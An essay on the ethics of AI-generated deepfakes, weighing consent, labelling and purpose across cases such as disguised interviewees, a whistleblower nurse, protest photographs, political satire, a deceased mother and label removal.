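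The company might reply that Doug could have used another tool. Boult considers a similar excuse in the case of 10,000 people who spread falsehoods about vaccines, in a campaign that would have succeeded without any one of them. Lepora and Goodin answer it by judging each contribution as it looks to someone still deciding whether to make it. If it might prove essential, learning later that it wasn't doesn't excuse the person who made it. A refusal does prevent less harm when other tools are available. But Boult notes that someone can be highly culpable for even a small part in something very bad, so the excuse is weakest for the worst fakes.

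### Why a perfect label may not be enough

Some alterations wrong the person shown even when they deceive nobody, as when Grok digitally undressed images of women. De Ruiter (2021) offers one explanation in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. De Ruiter thinks that whether a deepfake is morally problematic depends on whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The person's objection matters because other people know us by our faces and voices. Someone who makes realistic footage of a woman doing what she would refuse to do takes some control over how others come to know her. Kate, who discovered a fake sex video of herself, said that "you desperately want to say, 'That's not me!'" De Ruiter argues for a right to digital self-representation, which forbids realistic fakes that the person would object to.

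An alteration can also be wrong even when the person depicted consents to it. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign team, with his agreement, secretly commissions a fake recording of him abusing a minority. Anyone can tell it is a deepfake, so he can deny responsibility while it stirs up hatred and wins him votes. The recording is wrong because of what they intend it to do, even though he consented and nobody hid that it was fake.

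*Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses a harder case from Carl Öhman. B makes a pornographic deepfake of A from pictures that A posted publicly, using technology that guarantees nobody but B will ever learn that the deepfake exists. Öhman expects most people to think that B has done something wrong, although they don't condemn private sexual fantasies. He argues that deepfake pornography is wrong because it belongs to a wider system that degrades women, which we miss if we look only at A and B.

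Kirkpatrick replies that B would also wrong a rich, straight, white man. On this view, gender oppression explains how serious the wrong usually is, but not what it consists of. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, also points out that an argument about women as a group doesn't explain the complaint of the particular woman shown. Benn's own explanation is that turning someone's image into pornography requires their consent, even if nobody could recognise them in the result, because it still derives from a photograph of them.

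Kirkpatrick thinks deepfakes wrong people by taking over their authority to decide what others do with their likeness. Suppose A owes B £50, and B forges her signature on a cheque for that amount. B gets only what he is owed, but he still wrongs A, because whether to sign was her decision. On this view, labelling a deepfake doesn't remedy the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

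Kirkpatrick concedes that some people will still see B's video as a fantasy made with better equipment. An AI system doesn't have to settle that dispute, because no real request comes with Öhman's guarantees. Files leak, and the system can't check what a user will do with them. Any of these accounts gives it good reason to refuse to make sexual images of real people who haven't agreed.

Outside pornography, arguments from consent can forbid too much. Kirkpatrick allows an animator to draw a crude caricature of a politician, because the artist interprets her subject, but objects to software that processes the subject's face to simulate him. On that view, a cartoonist could draw a minister as a puppet but not use AI to make the same puppet from his photograph. The right De Ruiter defends would let the minister block any realistic satire he disliked. Leibowicz and Cardona quote a more workable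 principle from the human rights organisation WITNESS, that people whose words and actions are of legitimate public concern deserve less control over their likeness than private citizens do. Satire may target a minister's conduct in office but not his naked body.

### Three policies and what they cost

A company could let its system help with almost any lawful request and mark every result. Viewers could then judge the result knowing it was altered, and the system wouldn't have to guess at motives it can't check. Users who might otherwise choose free software that adds no marks would also be producing marked pictures. Journalists gain most, because they can disguise a witness at short notice or satirise a minister who would never consent. But they also lose something if altered copies spread and make viewers doubt real footage. The people shown lose more. Marks disappear when strangers repost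 a video, and a false accusation still does some damage when it is labelled. Labelling also doesn't give the people shown a chance to refuse.

The company could instead require evidence of consent. This leaves the decision with the person who has most to lose, but protects them only as well as the company checks the evidence. Collecting it can also be dangerous. To prove that a whistleblower agreed, a reporter might have to tell the company her name, which the disguise is meant to hide. The policy would also let powerful people block criticism by refusing consent. WITNESS wants creators to seek consent when they use a real person's likeness, but accepts that consent is sometimes neither feasible nor needed.

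A flat refusal to depict real people realistically is the hardest policy to cheat, since a liar gains nothing by claiming to be a journalist. Its mistakes are also easier to remedy, because a user who is wrongly refused can usually still hire an actor, draw a picture or write an article, while a person who is wrongly depicted may never get rid of the fake. But the policy also harms some people who need protection. It rules out realistic pictures of the nurse's movements and expressions, and without those she can't have a decoy that shows how she felt. Leibowicz and Cardona note that blocks on depicting politicians also stifle satire, and ask companies to explain how they weighed that loss.

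None of these policies suits every request. An AI system should refuse to make sexual images of people who haven't consented, or to fabricate evidence, because a single misuse can ruin someone and honest users lose little from the refusal. It can fairly ask for evidence of consent before putting a private person's recognisable face into realistic footage. It should help, and mark the result as altered, when the request is for a disguise that uses nobody else's face or for satire that no one could mistake for a recording.

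### What to find out

To tell these requests apart, the system needs to consider seven things.

| Question | Favours helping | Favours refusing |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Features that identify someone | Words, acts or details that viewers will treat as evidence |
| Whose likeness appears? | Nobody's, or a volunteer's | An identifiable private person's |
| Who has agreed? | Everyone recognisable, to this particular use | Someone has objected, or doesn't know |
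| What is it for? | Protection, obvious satire or private remembrance | Making people believe something false, or humiliating someone |
| Will the label survive? | It sits in the picture, close to what was changed | It is in the credits, or the user wants none |
| How bad is the likely harm? | Small, or easy to correct | Severe or permanent |
| Would something safer do? | No other method does the same job | A blur, a drawing or a real quotation would do |

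The system shouldn't add these factors up like points, because some can't compensate for others. A good label doesn't make up for missing consent to a sexual image, nor does the nurse's consent make up for invented testimony. Purpose is the hardest factor to check, since a liar and a reporter can make the same request, so the system should give more weight to what it can examine, such as the script, the faces and whether the user will accept a caption.

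An honest user loses little by keeping a caption that discloses the alteration, so a user's reaction to one is informative. Flattery, in the Blog of the APA, expects that virtually nobody would use a prominent label throughout a deepfaked scene, because it would distract viewers and spoil the film. That may be true of feature films, but the BBC has used such captions for disguised interviewees. A documentary maker who rejects one may have a good reason, and the system should ask what it is.

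### An interviewee behind an actor's face

A documentary maker uploads an interview with a recovering alcoholic and a video of an actor, and asks the system to put the actor's face on the speaker to protect the speaker's identity. The testimony stays the same. But someone could upload the same kinds of file to put a colleague's face on a friend who was filmed confessing to a theft. The two requests differ in whether the person whose face is added has agreed to it.

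De Ruiter distinguishes deepfakes of real people from "avatar deepfakes", which give a real person's speech and behaviour to an invented face. De Ruiter counts the film *Welcome to Chechnya* among the avatar deepfakes, but its faces came from volunteers. A volunteer's face hides the interviewee but also depicts the volunteer, so the system needs to ask about both people's consent.

The system should ask whether the interviewee wants the disguise, and whether the actor knows that she will appear to be an alcoholic. It could also ask for a few seconds of video in which the actor says what she has agreed to. An honest producer can get that clip in a minute, and requiring it would stop a lot of casual abuse. A determined liar could still fake it, and in the post Flattery imagines a deepfake of someone saying that she consented to the deepfake. If the user can't supply the clip, the system should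 offer an invented face, which hides the interviewee just as well. In either case, it should put the caption under the chin and leave the interviewee's words unchanged.

Some people would accept the producer's word, as broadcasters accept signed release forms. Others would want the actor to confirm through her own account. For a subject as stigmatising as addiction, the clip seems a fair minimum.

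### An invented face for a whistleblower

The nurse's crew has no volunteer and wants a face that belongs to no real person. The system should help without asking for her name or for proof that she agreed. Before the crew uploads anything, the system should ask how dangerous it would be if someone identified her. If the danger is serious, the crew shouldn't send her real face to a company's servers, and the system should recommend software that runs offline.

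Otherwise, it can offer several faces so the crew can reject any that resemble the nurse or someone they know. It can draft a caption saying that the face and voice are disguised but the words are her own, and point out details in the transcript that her managers might recognise.

The system can't rule out that the user has invented the whistleblower, with an actor reading a script and the decoy as an excuse to hide her. But a blur would work nearly as well for a hoaxer, so refusing the decoy wouldn't prevent much harm. The system should refuse to make the nurse say that the director ordered the deletion, even if the user insists that she approves. Someone who shares CBC's doubts about decoys would want the system to suggest a blur first. That makes sense for a short news item, but less so for a long interview in which viewers judge her by her manner.

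### New faces in a photograph of a protest

Suppose a human rights group asks an AI system to replace the faces of forty protesters in a photograph because the police might use it to make arrests. The group can't trace all forty, but most of them would probably prefer having their faces replaced to risking arrest. However, readers treat a news photograph as a record, and a still picture is easily separated from the caption disclosing the change. Individual expressions also matter less in a crowd than in an interview, so blurring the faces removes little useful information. The system should offer to blur them first and explain why.

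If the group still wants replacements, perhaps because rows of blurred faces make a peaceful crowd look sinister, the system can help if it uses invented faces, so that no real person appears to have been there, and puts the notice inside the picture. The expressions, the placards and the size of the crowd must stay the same. The system should also ask whether any of the people to be disguised are police officers. An officer hitting someone with a baton is acting in public on the state's behalf, and a new face could shield him from investigation. The system should refuse to add a particular person to the crowd or make calm people look angry, because the result would be false evidence.

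Many photojournalists would reject even the labelled version, and a system working for a news agency that bans synthetic pictures should follow that rule. A human rights group has a stronger duty to people who could go to prison, and may reasonably decide differently.

### A politician saying invented words

If a user asks for a realistic clip of a serving minister saying something she never said, with "AI-generated" across the bottom, the system should consider what the words are and what the clip is for. Leibowicz and Cardona compare two uses of Joe Biden's likeness: a real automated phone call that gave people misleading information about voting, and an imagined comedy in which Biden gives a gaffe-filled speech in the Oval Office. They think the call was clearly unacceptable. They also warn that if the comedy touched on how to vote, someone could use satire as cover for misleading people.

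The system should refuse to make the minister plausibly confess to taking a bribe. Such a confession isn't satire, and experiments suggest viewers would keep suspecting her despite the label. If the user wants to mock her, the system can offer something nobody would take for a recording, such as a puppet or an absurd setting. If the user wants to criticise her record, real quotations with dates would work better.

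Some clips are harder to classify, such as a 2018 video De Ruiter describes in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. After the first minutes, a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is speaking the words as a warning about deepfakes. The warning depends on a convincing fake, so a puppet would have made the point badly. The system could help with a video like this if both faces were on screen from the start, although some of the surprise would be lost.

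Defenders of free speech could reasonably call that too cautious, because it lets a company decide how realistic political comedy may be. De Ruiter's argument is a reason to refuse if Obama would object. But politicians have a weaker claim over pictures of their public conduct, which is a reason to help as long as the joke doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

### A dead mother at a family gathering

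A man asks for a short video of his late mother speaking, to play at a family gathering on her birthday. Everyone there will know she is dead, so the video is unlikely to deceive them, but nobody can ask her permission. De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who are best placed to know her wishes. The case is different if the person explicitly refused, as the actor Robin Williams did in a will that prohibits commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death.

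*Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?*, an article about therapists who use deepfakes with grieving patients, takes a similar view. It calls the practice unethical if the dead person had objected. If she hadn't, or if her relatives don't know what she wanted, it calls the practice permissible provided that the patient clearly benefits. A therapist can watch for that benefit and stop if the patient gets worse, which an AI system usually can't do.

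The system should ask whether the mother ever expressed a view, whether her other close relatives know about the plan, and what the clip will have her say. Leibowicz and Cardona report that when the company D-ID recreated victims of domestic violence who had died, it let their families help write the scripts. The mother's own letters would be the safest source. An invented "I forgive you" might comfort her son, but it would show her making a decision that was hers alone. Some people would let him choose whether to include the line, since he knows who wrote it. Others would agree with Kirkpatrick that only the people shown should author what they appear to do. Letting him choose seems right for a clip he watches alone, but not for one he plans to show to a sister who is still waiting to be forgiven.

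The system should be much slower to offer the son a replica of his mother that answers questions than a fixed clip. In *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, Young (2026) argues that people have a presumptive claim against unauthorised interactive copies of themselves. One of Young's examples is an engineer in *Star Trek* who becomes attached to a simulated colleague, then meets the real woman and expects her to behave as the simulation did. The son will never meet his mother again, so nothing will correct his memory of her if months of conversation with a replica change it. The system should refuse to make either the replica or the clip if she had said no, or if the user wants to influence a dispute over her will.

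### Taking off a label

Suppose a user uploads a realistic video of a real person and asks the system to clean up the corner, where a caption says "AI-generated". Removing the caption would change only what viewers know about the video, so it would contribute very directly to any deception that follows. The user may still mean no harm and just think the caption is ugly. The system should refuse to remove it, but should ask what is wrong with it and offer to move it, restyle it, translate it or write a clearer one.

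Some people have better reasons for wanting a label removed. A platform may have labelled a genuine photograph by mistake. The system can't confirm the mistake from a copy, so it should direct the photographer to the platform's appeals process and suggest that she submit the original camera file. A broadcaster may need a clean version of a programme to add captions in another language, but it should already have one in its archive.

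People will disagree most about trivial pictures. European law doesn't require a private person to label a family Christmas card, and refusing to remove a visible tag from a picture of a grandfather riding a reindeer would seem fussy. If the company's terms allow it, the system could remove the tag and leave the hidden mark in the file.
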